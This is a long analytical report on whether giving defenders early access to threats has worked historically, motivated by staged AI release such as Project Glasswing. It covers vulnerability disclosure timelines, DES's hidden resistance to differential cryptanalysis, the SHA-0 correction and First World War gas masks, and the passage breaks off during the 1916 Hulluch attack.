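# Did early access help defenders? Historical cases from codebreaking, chemical defence, software security and drones, and what they imply for staged AI release

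## What early access for defenders means and how to judge whether it worked

Early access for defenders means that the people who guard against a dangerous technique, weapon or software flaw get access to it before most attackers do. This can be deliberate, as when a researcher tells only the software company about a flaw, or it can happen because a government laboratory happened to discover the threat first. Supporters reason that, with the threat in hand, defenders can use the extra time to build a countermeasure (anything that detects, blocks or treats the harm, such as a mask, an antidote, a jammer or a software update) and distribute it before the harm begins.

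AI developers have recently based release decisions on this reasoning. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview, which is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, to selected organisations instead of releasing it generally. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing*, promises their defenders "a head start". Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) explain in *Beyond Glasswing* that the head start lets defenders sort and fix flaws and distribute the repairs before the same capability reaches attackers. The spread of an offensive capability to actors whom the defenders do not control is usually called diffusion. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the interval before diffusion an "adaptation buffer", a limited window in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

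Defenders can gain time and still be poorly prepared when it runs out. Ee and Kraprayoon give the example of China's zero-Covid policy, which kept the virus out for about two years. The country's vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and few of the vulnerable elderly took them, so a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended.

### Four dates and an inequality

Four dates are enough to show where a head start went:

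1. Possession: defenders first hold the technique, weapon, flaw or model.
2. Working countermeasure: something exists that stops or treats the harm when defenders test it.
3. Fielding: the countermeasure is in use among the people or systems at risk.
4. First use: attackers use the thing.

Development time (D) runs from possession to the working countermeasure, and fielding time (F) from there until the countermeasure is in use. Lead time (L) runs from possession to first use. Early access succeeds if

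D + F < L

and if the countermeasure still works against what attackers eventually use. The added condition matters because attackers choose last. They can see a mask or an updated program and look for something it does not stop, so a countermeasure can pass every test on the second date and fail on the fourth.

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, makes a similar comparison for cryptography. Replacing today's encryption comes too late if the years needed to replace it, plus the years data must stay secret, exceed the years until someone builds a quantum computer able to break it. The secrecy period is included because an eavesdropper can store messages now and read them later. With gas or a computer worm, the harm starts with the attack, so the other two terms are enough.

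Much of the evidence on these dates comes from software, which has its own terms. An exploit is a program or method that uses a flaw to gain control or do harm. A patch is an update that removes the flaw, but it protects only the machines it is installed on. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has issued a patch.

The closest match to the four dates comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws. Its *What Does Success Mean in CVD?* (CVD is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means telling the maker about a flaw privately and publishing later) lists six events: the maker learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, the fix is deployed, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and someone observes attacks. It also sets out twelve orderings of these events that a good process should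 produce. "Fix ready before attacks observed" and "fix deployed before attacks observed" are separate entries. A maker can achieve the first alone, but the second usually requires every user to act, and users who must act have to hear about the flaw first.

So fielding a defence can itself cut the lead time short. A public notice about a software flaw reaches attackers too, and CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* mentions that people can also find a flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program. A company that runs its software on its own servers avoids much of this risk, since it can install the fix without announcing anything. Otherwise, users have to install the fix before attackers exploit the announced flaw. In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş studied 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure and found that the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000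 times once the flaws were public.

### The share protected on the day of first use

The inequality treats fielding as a single date, but fielding is almost always gradual. Masks reach one division before another, and patches spread over months. The measure should therefore also include the share of those at risk who have the countermeasure on the day attackers first use the capability.

For example, suppose a program runs on 100,000 machines (all numbers here are invented). Its maker learns of a flaw on day 0 and has a working patch on day 20, and attackers first use the flaw on day 120. If owners install the patch at a steady 400 machines a day, it covers only 40,000 machines by then. The defenders won by 100 days if we judge by the date of the patch, but 60,000 machines were still open to attack. If "fielded" means installed on 90% of machines, the patch is not fielded until day 245, which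 is 125 days after the first attack.

With the same numbers, writing the patch in 10 days instead of 20 would have protected another 4,000 machines, while installing it twice as fast would have protected another 40,000. If attackers found a variant that defeats the patch on a quarter of the machines that have it, effective protection would fall from 40% to 30%.

According to CyberScoop, Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations in 2025 and found that they had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Anthropic's first update on Glasswing says the software industry customarily publishes the details of a flaw about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users have time to install it. That is only two days longer than Verizon's median.

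Average speed can also hide a fall in the share of security findings that teams close. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites data from the security company Qualys in which the median time to close a finding stayed at nine days while the workload grew by 78% and teams reached a smaller share of the findings.

The protected 40% may also differ from the other 60%. Sistany argues that organisations make cheap repairs first, and that the expensive ones left over tend to involve flaws in a system's basic design, which attackers value. Sistany concedes that attackers also prize some flaws that are cheap to fix. Owners who install fixes late probably differ from those who install them early, too. Ee and Kraprayoon say that hospitals, utilities and port authorities run critical systems and chronically underinvest in security. If these organisations install fixes last, 40% coverage prevents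 less than 40% of the harm.

*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) traced intrusions that exploited a flaw in phf, a small program that shipped with common web servers. Jennifer Myers published the flaw on 5 February 1996, and advisories explaining the fix followed within weeks. Reported intrusions did not rise much until August, after someone had released a script that let unskilled people carry out the attack, and they continued until November 1998. Defenders had the fix for half a year before most of the attacks, and attackers still found unprotected servers two years after that.

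### Four outcomes

The dates and the share together sort a case into one of four outcomes. The right-hand column applies each to the invented program above.

| Outcome | On the day of first use | The invented program |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | Nearly everyone at risk has a countermeasure that works | 95,000 machines have the patch |
| Harm reduced | The countermeasure works, and a substantial part of those at risk have it | 40,000 machines have the patch |
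| Countermeasure made but not fielded in time | It exists and works, but few or none of those at risk have it | The maker finishes the patch on day 20 and releases it on day 119 |
| No working countermeasure | Nothing available stops what attackers use | The patch fails, or attackers use a variant it does not cover |

The boundaries are not sharp, and what counts as "substantial" is a judgement. The date of first use is also sometimes a poor one to judge by. A spy service may use a flaw against a handful of targets years before criminals use it on everyone, and the phf attacks became common only once attackers had the script. Where narrow use came well before mass use, both dates count, and a countermeasure can be too late for the first but in time for the second.

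### What defenders can hold

Defenders may hold the technique itself. The designers of the DES cipher knew an attack on it that other researchers had not published, and the intelligence agency behind the EternalBlue exploit had working attack code. Holding the technique allows the best tests, because defenders can try a countermeasure against the real attack. It also creates a conflict when the holder wants to use the technique. Cyber weapons differ from missiles in that revealing too much about one lets the other side make it ineffective, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes. An agency that wants to keep its exploit therefore has reason to say nothing, and if it stays silent, the people at risk get no early access.

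Other defenders have only a warning that a gas, a software flaw or a type of drone exists or is coming. The warning may be detailed or may rest on a single report. The companies that receive advance notice of flaws from Microsoft are in this position. A warning is easy to share, and it can reach the people who must field a countermeasure. But warnings can be vague, and a countermeasure built from a description may not work against the actual threat.

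Project Glasswing instead gives its members a tool that finds weaknesses. It finds many flaws, each with its own four dates, so the inequality has to hold for every one, with the same engineers writing the patches and the same administrators installing them. The lead time for a single flaw ends when an attacker finds that flaw by any means, and the lead time for all the remaining flaws ends when attackers get a comparable tool.

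### Gaps in the historical record

The success rate of early access is hard to estimate from history because successes leave few records. If a software maker quietly repairs a flaw and no attack follows, there are no victims, no inquiry and often no published date. Secrets that never leaked are even harder to find. CERT/CC leaves the creation of an exploit out of its list of events because observers nearly always infer it later, from a published exploit or an attack. Arbaugh and colleagues make a similar point about the original discovery of a flaw, since the discoverer may never tell anyone.

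The public records of these dates are incomplete and unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected public machine-readable records on 3,758 software flaws with evidence of attacks. Only 15.7% had a dated patch, and none had the date on which the maker learned of the flaw, so nobody can compute D for any of them from these records. Most of the attack dates were actually the dates on which a catalogue listed the flaw. In a first run, 40% of the attack dates were the dates on which somebody had published exploit code. Correcting that error cut the median delay from 39.5 days to 10.6 among flaws whose patch came after the recorded attack. Even a correct record of first use shows only that attacks had begun by that date, so recorded lead times tend to look longer than they were.

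The benefit of early access is the harm that would have happened without it minus the harm that did happen, and the record contains only the harm that did happen. Eric Rescorla raised this difficulty for software in 2004, as Sistany recounts. If somebody else would soon have found the same flaw, finding it helps less than it appears to. A good outcome may also be luck. CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* lists the 70 orders in which its six events can occur, with the frequency of each if every permitted next event were equally likely. Under that assumption, a fix is deployed before the first observed attack in just under 19% of histories by chance alone. The figure is not a forecast, because equal odds are a modelling convention and the model ignores how long events take. It does mean that a single case in which the fix came before the attack is weak evidence that the head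 start produced that order.

Finally, well-documented cases are not a random sample. Arbaugh and colleagues warned that reports of intrusions are "self-selecting", and they studied the three flaws with the most incidents. Disasters attract investigators, which tilts the record towards failure, but companies and governments also like to describe their successful programmes, and nobody knows the net effect.

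The nine cases that follow can therefore show which of the four steps took up the time, and whether the same step fails in different fields, but not how often early access works. Each case needed documents with usable dates for most of the steps, which excluded anything still classified. The cases also had to come from several fields, so that a habit of the software industry would not be mistaken for a general rule, and they had to include AI. The five fields are codebreaking (the DES cipher), chemical defence (gas masks in the First World War, and antidotes to lewisite and nerve agents), software security (EternalBlue and the WannaCry worm, Microsoft's advance notices, and secret coordination before the disclosure of flaws such as Meltdown and Spectre), small drones, and AI. The two AI cases, OpenAI's staged release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 and Project Glasswing, test the claim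 directly, because in both a developer held a model back while others had time to prepare.

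## The DES cipher and an attack its designers knew sixteen years before it was published

In 1971 Lloyds Bank in London asked IBM how to protect messages between its cash machines and its computer, according to a declassified history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own. IBM's answer grew into the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US National Bureau of Standards adopted in 1977 for unclassified government data. It became the most widely used cipher in the world.

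While designing DES, IBM's team knew a powerful way of breaking ciphers that nobody had published. They built DES to resist it and kept quiet. Outside researchers published the same method in 1990. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team, then explained the design rules and the reason for the silence in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*.

### How DES scrambles a message

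A block cipher turns a fixed-size block of text into a scrambled block of the same size. A secret key controls the scrambling, and anyone who has the key can reverse it. DES scrambles 64 bits at a time, about eight characters, with a 56-bit key. The rest of the cipher is public, so its security depends on keeping the key secret.

DES splits the block into two 32-bit halves and processes them in 16 rounds. In each round, a function mixes one half with 48 bits taken from the key, and DES combines the result with the other half by XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The halves then swap roles.

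The function's main components are eight lookup tables called S-boxes. Each S-box takes six message bits that have been XORed with six key bits and outputs four bits. Neighbouring S-boxes share two message bits, so 32 message bits fill 48 input positions. A fixed shuffle, the permutation P, then spreads the 32 output bits across different S-boxes in the next round. The S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of DES. If they were linear too, an attacker could write the whole cipher as a set of linear equations and solve them for the key.

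### Differential cryptanalysis

Differential cryptanalysis traces the difference between two messages through the rounds of the cipher. An attacker who tried to trace a single message, even with its encrypted version in hand, would soon lose track of it because unknown key bits enter at every S-box. The attacker therefore picks two messages whose XOR has a chosen value and gets the target's machine to encrypt both.

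The key cancels out of the difference. Take four bits of each message, say 1011 and 0010, whose XOR is 1001. If the key bits are 0110, the machine turns the two into 1101 and 0100, and the XOR of those is still 1001. In general, writing ⊕ for XOR,

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

for any key k. So the attacker can know the difference that enters an S-box without knowing the key.

The output difference is uncertain, but some values are much more likely than others. In Coppersmith's example, the input difference is 110100, and the 64 possible inputs to an S-box form 32 pairs with that difference. There are 16 possible output differences, so an even spread would give each of them two pairs. Instead, eight never occur, and 0010 occurs for eight of the 32 pairs. An attacker who knows that the input difference is 110100 can guess that the output difference is 0010 and be right a quarter of the time.

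Biham and Shamir (1993), the Israeli cryptographers who published the method, show in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* how this reveals key bits. Suppose a pair of messages supplies the same S-box with 000001 and 110101 before the key enters, and the output difference is 1101. Only eight of the 64 possible inputs are consistent with that. The attacker knows the bits before the key enters, so each of the eight inputs corresponds to one value of the six key bits, which leaves eight candidates out of 64. Another pair, with inputs 100001 and 010101 and output difference 0011, leaves six candidates, only two of which are among the eight. A pair with a different input difference can separate those two.

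This works directly only on the last round, where the encrypted text contains what went into the S-boxes. The attacker must also know what difference the earlier rounds left behind, and to predict it needs a pattern that gives a likely difference after each round, starting from the chosen one. Cryptographers call an S-box active if the difference entering it is not zero. The probability of the whole pattern is roughly the product of the probabilities at all the active S-boxes. Most pairs of messages don't follow the pattern and suggest random keys, but the few that do all suggest the right key, which stands out once the attacker has enough pairs.

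### The defence IBM built

IBM's team knew all this by 1974 and called it the "T attack". Since the attacker multiplies probabilities, the designers could make every active S-box expensive and force every pattern to contain many of them. Coppersmith lists the rules for the S-boxes, and these five do most of the work:

- S-3: if the two outer input bits stay fixed and the four middle bits vary, each of the 16 outputs occurs exactly once.
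- S-4: if two inputs differ in one bit, the outputs differ in at least two.
- S-5: if two inputs differ in exactly the two middle bits, the outputs again differ in at least two.
- S-6: if two inputs differ in their first two bits and agree in their last two, the outputs are not the same.
- S-7: for any input difference other than zero, at most eight of the 32 pairs share an output difference.

Coppersmith's example, with eight pairs of 32, is exactly at the limit that S-7 allows.

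Three more rules govern the permutation P. Two of the four output bits of each S-box go to middle inputs in the next round, and two go to the end inputs that neighbouring S-boxes share (P-1). The four bits reach six different S-boxes, and no two bits reach the same one (P-2). If S-box A feeds a middle input of S-box B, then B does not feed a middle input of A (P-3).

Suppose that a round has only one active S-box. Its neighbours share its outer input bits, so the input difference must lie in the two middle bits, and S-4 or S-5 then makes at least two output bits differ. Each of those bits activates an S-box in the round before or the round after, and P-2 ensures that these are different S-boxes. P-3 rules out a pattern with only one active S-box in every round. If two neighbouring S-boxes are active, S-3 and S-6 prevent both output differences from being zero, so the difference has to spread.

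Arguments of this kind gave Coppersmith a lower bound of 1.6 active S-boxes per round on average, with one exception. Under S-7 each of them contributes a factor of at most 1/4. An attacker can bypass a round or two at each end of DES, so the pattern has to hold for about 12 of the 16 rounds. That means at least 12 × 1.6 = 19.2 active S-boxes, and a probability of at most

(1/4)^19.2 = 2^-38.4

or about one in 360 billion. The calculation treats the S-boxes as independent. Coppersmith concedes that they are not, but thinks the result hardly changes.

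The exception has three neighbouring S-boxes active in every other round and none in between, an average of 1.5 per round. Over 12 rounds that makes 18 active S-boxes, and S-7 alone would have allowed a probability as high as one in 69 billion. The team therefore added another rule, S-8, to make this pattern as unlikely as they could. In the finished cipher, the output differences of the best three S-boxes are all zero with probability 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1/234. This has to happen six times over 12 rounds, which has a probability of about one in 160 trillion.

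Biham and Shamir built their attack on this pattern. Their 1992 paper, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES*, presented the first published attack on the whole cipher that was faster than trying every key. The attack needs about 2^47 (140 trillion) chosen messages of eight bytes each. The target's own machine would have to encrypt them, which would take about 24 years at 1.5 megabytes a second. Matsui's *25 Years of Linear Cryptanalysis* (2018) reports a computer search confirming that no better pattern exists.

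### What the advance knowledge was worth

Researchers can remove the protection from a cipher, unlike from most defences, and attack the result. Biham and Shamir did this with 16-round DES, changing one part at a time.

| Version of DES | Chosen messages needed |
|---|---|
| As published | 2^47 (140 trillion) |
| Same S-boxes, in one particular other order | 2^38 (270 billion) |
| One entry changed in one S-box | 2^33 (8.6 billion) |
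| S-boxes with perfectly even difference tables | 2^26 (67 million) |
| S-boxes filled at random | 2^21 (2 million) |
| S-boxes whose rows are random permutations | 2^44 to 2^48 |

Randomly filled S-boxes make DES about 67 million times easier to attack, but that figure overstates the value of the designers' secret. The ciphers in the last row keep only rule S-3, and most of them are about as strong as the real one. A careful designer might have chosen S-3 for other reasons. Knowing the attack did not by itself give later researchers a good defence. After 1990, several of them proposed even tables to stop it, since an even table makes no output difference more likely than the others. But even tables let a single active S-box produce a zero output difference, which S-3 forbids, and this made the patterns used in the attack much more likely.

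The FEAL cipher better shows what skilled designers did without knowing the attack. Shimizu and Miyaguchi of the Japanese telephone company NTT designed it for small processors and published it in 1987 with four rounds. Matsui calls it the first commercially successful cipher in Japan. In 1988 Bert den Boer broke it with between 100 and 10,000 chosen messages. Sean Murphy needed 20 in 1990, and Biham and Shamir needed eight in 1991. NTT had meanwhile moved to eight rounds, which could be broken with about 128 chosen messages, and then offered any even number of rounds. Biham and Shamir could break every version with up to 31 rounds faster than by trying all the keys.

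The attack also breaks four rounds of DES with eight messages, so a fair comparison uses the same number of rounds for both ciphers. With 16 rounds, it needs 2^29 chosen messages to break FEAL and 2^47 to break DES, about 260,000 times as many.

Other designs did no better. The hash function Snefru came with a $1,000 reward for breaking its two-pass version, which Biham and Shamir did in three minutes on a personal computer. A 16-round version of the cipher Khafre took about an hour. GDES, a variant meant to run faster than DES without loss of security, could be broken with six chosen messages. Biham and Shamir attributed these failures to designers who relied on "ad-hoc heuristic arguments" because they had no theory to work from. IBM and the NSA already had much of that theory but had not published it.

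### The silence and the suspicion

The Bureau published all of DES in March 1975 and invited comments. Anyone could read the S-boxes, but IBM did not explain why it had chosen those numbers. In 1976 a Stanford group that included Martin Hellman worked out several of the design rules by reverse engineering, so critics could tell that somebody had arranged the tables for a purpose. At a public workshop, Walter Tuchman, who led the IBM work, said he had changed the S-boxes to meet a security requirement he had not previously known about, according to *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by NIST, the Bureau's successor.

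Experts at a second workshop, in September 1977, judged the cipher sound but complained that they could not assess it fully without the design criteria. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), IBM answered that the NSA had found sensitive information in its tests and had asked IBM not to discuss it. Critics suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read DES messages at will.

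According to Coppersmith, the S-boxes hid a strength, though outsiders in 1977 could not tell whether it was a strength or a weakness. After discussions with the NSA, the team concluded that publishing the design criteria would reveal differential cryptanalysis, which works against many ciphers, and so weaken the "competitive advantage the United States enjoyed over other countries" in cryptography.

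The evidence since then favours Coppersmith. Within days of Shamir revealing the method at a conference in August 1990, the programmer John Gilmore inferred that the designers had known about the attack or something like it. In *Adi Shamir and Eli Biham reveal "Differential Cryptanalysis"* (1990), he noted that the attack as it then stood beat brute force at 15 rounds but failed at 16, the number DES uses, and that almost any change to the cipher made it weaker. This does not rule out some other weakness. Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack his team had known, and he would not say.

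The NSA's contribution to the defence is still unclear. The Senate committee found that the agency had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes and had not tampered with the design. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) quotes the NSA official Dickie George as saying, "We had to change the S-boxes". The two accounts are compatible if "tampering" means weakening, but they give the NSA rather different roles.

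The American advantage that Coppersmith gave as the reason for silence existed only if other people's ciphers were vulnerable to the attack, as FEAL was. That secrecy left FEAL's users exposed, though Matsui's history lists only attacks by researchers, and nobody outside the agencies knows whether a spy service ever read their messages. The NSA's history describes an internal argument over DES. A good public cipher could spread to foreign governments and drug traffickers whose messages the agency wanted to read, but Soviet interception of American telephone calls was a reason to have one. Decades later, the agency faced a similar conflict over a software exploit that it kept for its own use.

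### Attacks the defence did not cover

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published linear cryptanalysis. It looks for a set of message bits and a set of encrypted bits whose combined XOR equals an XOR of key bits more often, or less often, than half the time. With enough messages, even a small bias reveals the key bits. The attacker must know what the messages say but does not have to choose them.

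The strongest bias in DES is in the fifth S-box. According to Schneier's *Differential and Linear Cryptanalysis*, one of its input bits equals the XOR of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 inputs, where chance would give 32. Shamir noticed this in 1985, eight years before Matsui used it to attack the full cipher. IBM's rule against linear behaviour, S-2, covered output bits only one at a time. Coppersmith says a stronger rule covering combinations of output bits would have helped, but as far as he remembers, the team did not have one.

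In the summer of 1993, Matsui used linear cryptanalysis to break a DES key with 12 workstations, 50 days and 2^43 (about 9 trillion) known messages. The attack posed little practical threat, since few attackers could collect that many messages under one key. But DES had not been optimised against it, and Matsui thought the designers had been unlucky in how they ordered the eight S-boxes. He tried all 40,320 orders and found that 85% resist linear cryptanalysis better than the one in DES, many of them without weakening the cipher against differential cryptanalysis.

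The critics were largely right about the 56-bit key, which was a more serious weakness. According to the NSA's history, the agency worked to strengthen DES against everything except a brute-force search through all the keys, but also tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine with a million chips could search every key in about a day. The Bureau replied that DES was adequate for its expected life and that it would review the standard every five years.

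In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built such a machine. NIST puts its cost at about $130,000 and the average search at 4.5 days. MIT CSAIL's lecture slide *Data Encryption Standard (DES)* gives $200,000 and a demonstration that took 56 hours. Each extra key bit doubles the work, so an average search on this machine would have taken more than three years with a 64-bit key and 25 minutes with the 48-bit key the NSA wanted.

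The designers' advance knowledge concerned only differential cryptanalysis. A longer key would not have helped against that attack, as Gilmore pointed out in 1990, and better S-boxes do nothing against a search through the keys.

### The NSA's correction to the SHA hash function

Something similar happened in the 1990s with a hash function, which condenses a message of any length into a short fingerprint. Digital signatures rely on these fingerprints, so it must be infeasible to find a collision, meaning two messages with the same fingerprint. NIST adopted the NSA's design, the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), as a standard in May 1993. In April 1994 NIST announced a correction to a "minor flaw" that government mathematicians had discovered, but did not say what the flaw was. That July, NIST admitted in its *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash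 Standard* (1994) that the flaw had made SHA "less secure than had been thought". It approved the corrected version, SHA-1, in April 1995.

The first public attack on the original, now called SHA-0, came in 1998. In *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*, Chabaud and Joux used a method related to differential cryptanalysis to cut the work of finding a collision from about 2^80 steps to 2^61. The method gave no advantage against SHA-1, and they called this strong evidence that the correction had made the function safer. Joux announced an actual SHA-0 collision in 2004, after about 80,000 hours of processor time.

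Anyone could compare the two versions from 1994 on, yet a public attack took about four years to appear. DES had the same advantage for longer. IBM published its S-boxes in full, and the countermeasure did not reveal the attack for 15 years.

### The dates

Nobody has reported a differential attack on real DES traffic, so the publication date has to substitute for the date of first use. That probably understates the lead time for DES, unless an intelligence service found the method independently and also kept it secret.

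| Threat and people at risk | Defenders knew | Countermeasure | Attack public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis, DES users | By 1974 | In the design published in March 1975 | August 1990 | Harm prevented |
| Differential cryptanalysis, FEAL users | By 1974, at IBM and the NSA | Design rules existed but stayed secret | 1988 to 1990 | Made but not fielded in time |
| Linear cryptanalysis, DES users | No evidence that they did | Partial, through rule S-2 | 1993 | No head start; attack impractical |
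| Key search, DES users | 1977, in public | Triple DES | 1998 | Made but only partly fielded |
| Collisions in SHA-0 | By April 1994 | SHA-1, April 1995 | 1998 | Harm prevented for those who switched |

The designers of DES took at most a year or so to develop a defence against differential cryptanalysis, and their lead time was about 16 years. The defence was part of the cipher before anyone sold a DES device, so fielding it took no separate effort. A bank that bought a device was protected from the first day, even if nobody there had heard of the attack.

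Triple DES, which encrypts each block three times with two or three keys, had no such advantage. According to NIST, Tuchman and the Bureau knew in the 1970s that triple encryption would lengthen the key, but owners of existing equipment had to switch to it. Around 2000, two years after the key-search machine, NIST described ordinary 56-bit DES as still widely used to protect financial transactions.

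## Gas masks in the First World War: chlorine, phosgene and mustard gas

Unlike DES, which protected its users without any effort from them, a gas mask worked only if the soldier had received it, kept it in good repair and got it on within seconds. Between April 1915 and July 1917 German forces introduced three important gases on the Western Front, and the British had some advance knowledge of each. Deserters warned of chlorine shortly before the first attack, and intelligence identified phosgene months ahead. British chemists tested mustard gas the year before the Germans fired it. The army had a countermeasure ready only for phosgene.

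### Chlorine and the deserters

In the spring of 1915, German troops dug thousands of cylinders of chlorine, which injures the lungs, into their trenches around the Belgian town of Ypres and waited for the wind to blow towards the Allies. Jones (2015), in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, writes that at least two German soldiers deserted to the French before the attack, gave detailed information and produced rudimentary gas masks.

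Some of this reached British units. Auld (1918), in *Gas and Flame in Modern Warfare*, describes an infantry officer in the trenches south of Ypres who heard in mid-April that a deserter had spoken of tanks of poison gas already in place in the German lines. Headquarters passed the statement on "for what it is worth", and nobody believed it.

The disbelief had some basis. In October 1914 the Germans had fired shells containing an irritant at British-Indian troops, who did not notice it. In January 1915 German tear gas failed against the Russians because the liquid did not vaporise in the cold. Allied officers assumed that the next attempt would have as little effect. According to *Gases in Modern Warfare*, a 1918 editorial in the Journal of the American Medical Association, gas attacks had seemed so unlikely in 1914 that the Allies did not take the first reports seriously.

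On 22 April 1915 the wind turned, and the Germans released 150 tonnes of chlorine against French positions north of Ypres. They advanced two and a half miles by nightfall. Nobody can calculate how many people the gas killed. Jones, in *Walking the Five Battles of Ypres*, suggests between 800 and 1,400 deaths and calls the often-repeated figure of 5,000 a propaganda exaggeration.

Three weeks later, on 13 May, an MP named McNeill asked the government what it had done with the warning. According to the UK Parliament record, Tennant, the Under-Secretary of State for War, said he was not aware that the prisoner had said which gas the Germans would use. He said it would hardly have been possible to provide protection against every gas in a fortnight. He also said that any warning had gone to the officers at the front, who had not passed it on to the War Office or asked for any protection.

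Tennant was right that an unnamed gas is hard to prepare for. By July British chemists were trying to design one mask against a list of candidates that at one point exceeded 70. But chlorine was an easy case. It reacts readily with other substances, so chemicals that neutralise it were simple to find, and the first respirators were pads of cotton soaked in washing soda. Lord Kitchener, the war minister, appealed to the women of Britain to sew them, and within days the War Office had millions. The Germans made nine more chlorine attacks during the month-long battle, but British soldiers with wet pads over their mouths limited the German gains to a few short lengths of front-line trench.

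Two weeks would therefore probably have been long enough to provide crude protection if somebody had identified the gas as chlorine and the right people had believed it. According to Tennant, the commanders who had the warning asked for nothing, and officials in the department that could have ordered pads did not know they were needed.

Soldiers also needed training to use the pads. When the Germans attacked again on 24 May, one British regiment was almost unharmed in the thickest part of the cloud, while the battalions on either side had serious losses. Its officers had seen the April attack and had made every man practise. Elsewhere, men took their pads off in the cloud to wet them again, or dipped them in plain water, which washed the chemicals out. When a medical officer asked several gassed men why they had not put their respirators on, they said they had, and pointed to the pads strapped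 across their chests.

### Phosgene and the treated helmets

By the summer the army had a better design, a flannel hood soaked in the same kind of solution as the pads. It covered the whole head and tucked into the jacket. Factories were already making it when chemists at the Anti-Gas Department in London decided that hydrogen cyanide and phosgene were the gases the Germans were most likely to use next. Phosgene is harder to stop than chlorine because it reacts with so little. Its effects are also less obvious at first, since a man can breathe it, feel almost well and die suddenly several hours later.

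Intelligence reports kept arriving, and many were worthless. One described a German soldier at a Berlin menagerie killing a camel and an elephant by spraying them with black bubbles. Persistent rumours of a huge hydrogen cyanide attack, which never came, were harder to dismiss because the troops had no protection against the gas.

Then the British obtained a full set of notes from secret lectures to senior German officers. The notes described a large attack planned for Flanders in December 1915, before Christmas, with phosgene mixed into the chlorine. Auld does not say how or exactly when the British got the notes. The notes matched what the chemists had already concluded, so they were easier to believe than the story about the elephant.

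The army responded with the P helmet, the same hood treated with a different chemical, sodium phenate. Chemists made it from carbolic acid and caustic soda, which rotted flannel and could burn the face, so they switched to two layers of flannelette and added glycerine. A valve let the wearer breathe out without spoiling the chemicals. The treatment weakened in air, so repair factories in France washed and re-dipped helmets from the front. None of this needed a new industry, and many soldiers had P helmets by the Battle of Loos in late September.

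The weather also helped. Winds in Flanders blow mostly from the west, towards the German lines, and the Germans made no gas attacks on the British between early June and December. If the wind had favoured the Germans in July, phosgene would have reached men whose hoods could stop only chlorine.

The attack came before dawn on 19 December on a three-mile front north of Ypres. A prisoner had revealed the plan, and British guns shelled the German trenches on 15 December, but they had too few shells to disrupt the preparations. Auld says the men in the front line had their helmets on within a minute. Of twenty German raiding parties that followed the gas, only two patrols reached the British line.

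### Did the helmets of December 1915 stop phosgene?

Accounts conflict on how well the British troops were protected that morning. Tattersfield (2020), in *The First Phosgene Attack on British Troops*, says the helmets had not been treated against phosgene. Nicholson-Roberts, in *Phosgene use in World War 1 and early evaluations of pathophysiology*, a medical review, says treated respirators existed but the troops at Ypres that day were "inadequately protected". Jones, who has worked on the early British masks in the National Archives, credits the rapid issue of an improved helmet with defeating the attack. Auld says investigators did not blame the helmet for any casualties.

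Tattersfield is probably wrong about the treatment. Auld mentions that some men pulled their helmets off in the gas because the cloth smelled strongly of carbolic, which they mistook for gas leaking in. Carbolic acid was an ingredient of the new treatment but not the old one. Auld was defending the helmet and had no reason to invent a fatal drawback. The confusion may come from the next version, the PH helmet, which added hexamine to strengthen the protection. According to Royal Irish's *16th (Irish) Division Gassed, Battle of Hulluch*, the army dipped all its helmets in the PH mixture from January 1916, a few weeks after the attack.

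Auld's claim that the helmet never failed is too strong. It rests on interviews with gassed men who survived, and a man whose helmet had failed badly was less likely to be among them. Auld was also writing for American readers in 1918, when it was important that recruits trusted their masks. Auld himself says the P helmet could deal with "reasonable concentrations", up to three parts of phosgene in 10,000 of air. That fits Nicholson-Roberts's verdict well enough, as well as Jones's remark that the hoods had some success against phosgene but let high concentrations through.

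Most of the casualties Auld lists had other causes. The alarm was slow to reach the support trenches, and some gunners smelled gas before they heard any warning. Men had to undo an overcoat, a jacket and a waistcoat before they could tuck the helmet in. Some had left their helmets in a dugout. Many who had breathed a little phosgene had not been told to lie still, and they walked a mile or more through mud to a dressing station. This was the worst thing they could do, because exertion brings on the collapse.

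Tattersfield gives deaths for two of the worst-hit battalions but no total for the day. The war diary of the 1/4th King's Own Yorkshire Light Infantry records 24 deaths from gas and six from other causes. The 1/4th Duke of Wellington's lost 25 men. Auld calls the casualties small given the size of the cloud and the number of troops in it.

### Hulluch and the box respirator

The Germans responded by making the clouds denser. On 27 April 1916 they attacked the 16th (Irish) Division near Hulluch, in northern France. Their first cloud was mostly smoke and hurt few people. Some soldiers thought their gas helmets were now useless and threw them away, and others no longer kept them pinned to their chests. Two hours later a second cloud crossed the same trenches. It was pure gas, strong enough to turn brass buttons green and jam machine guns.

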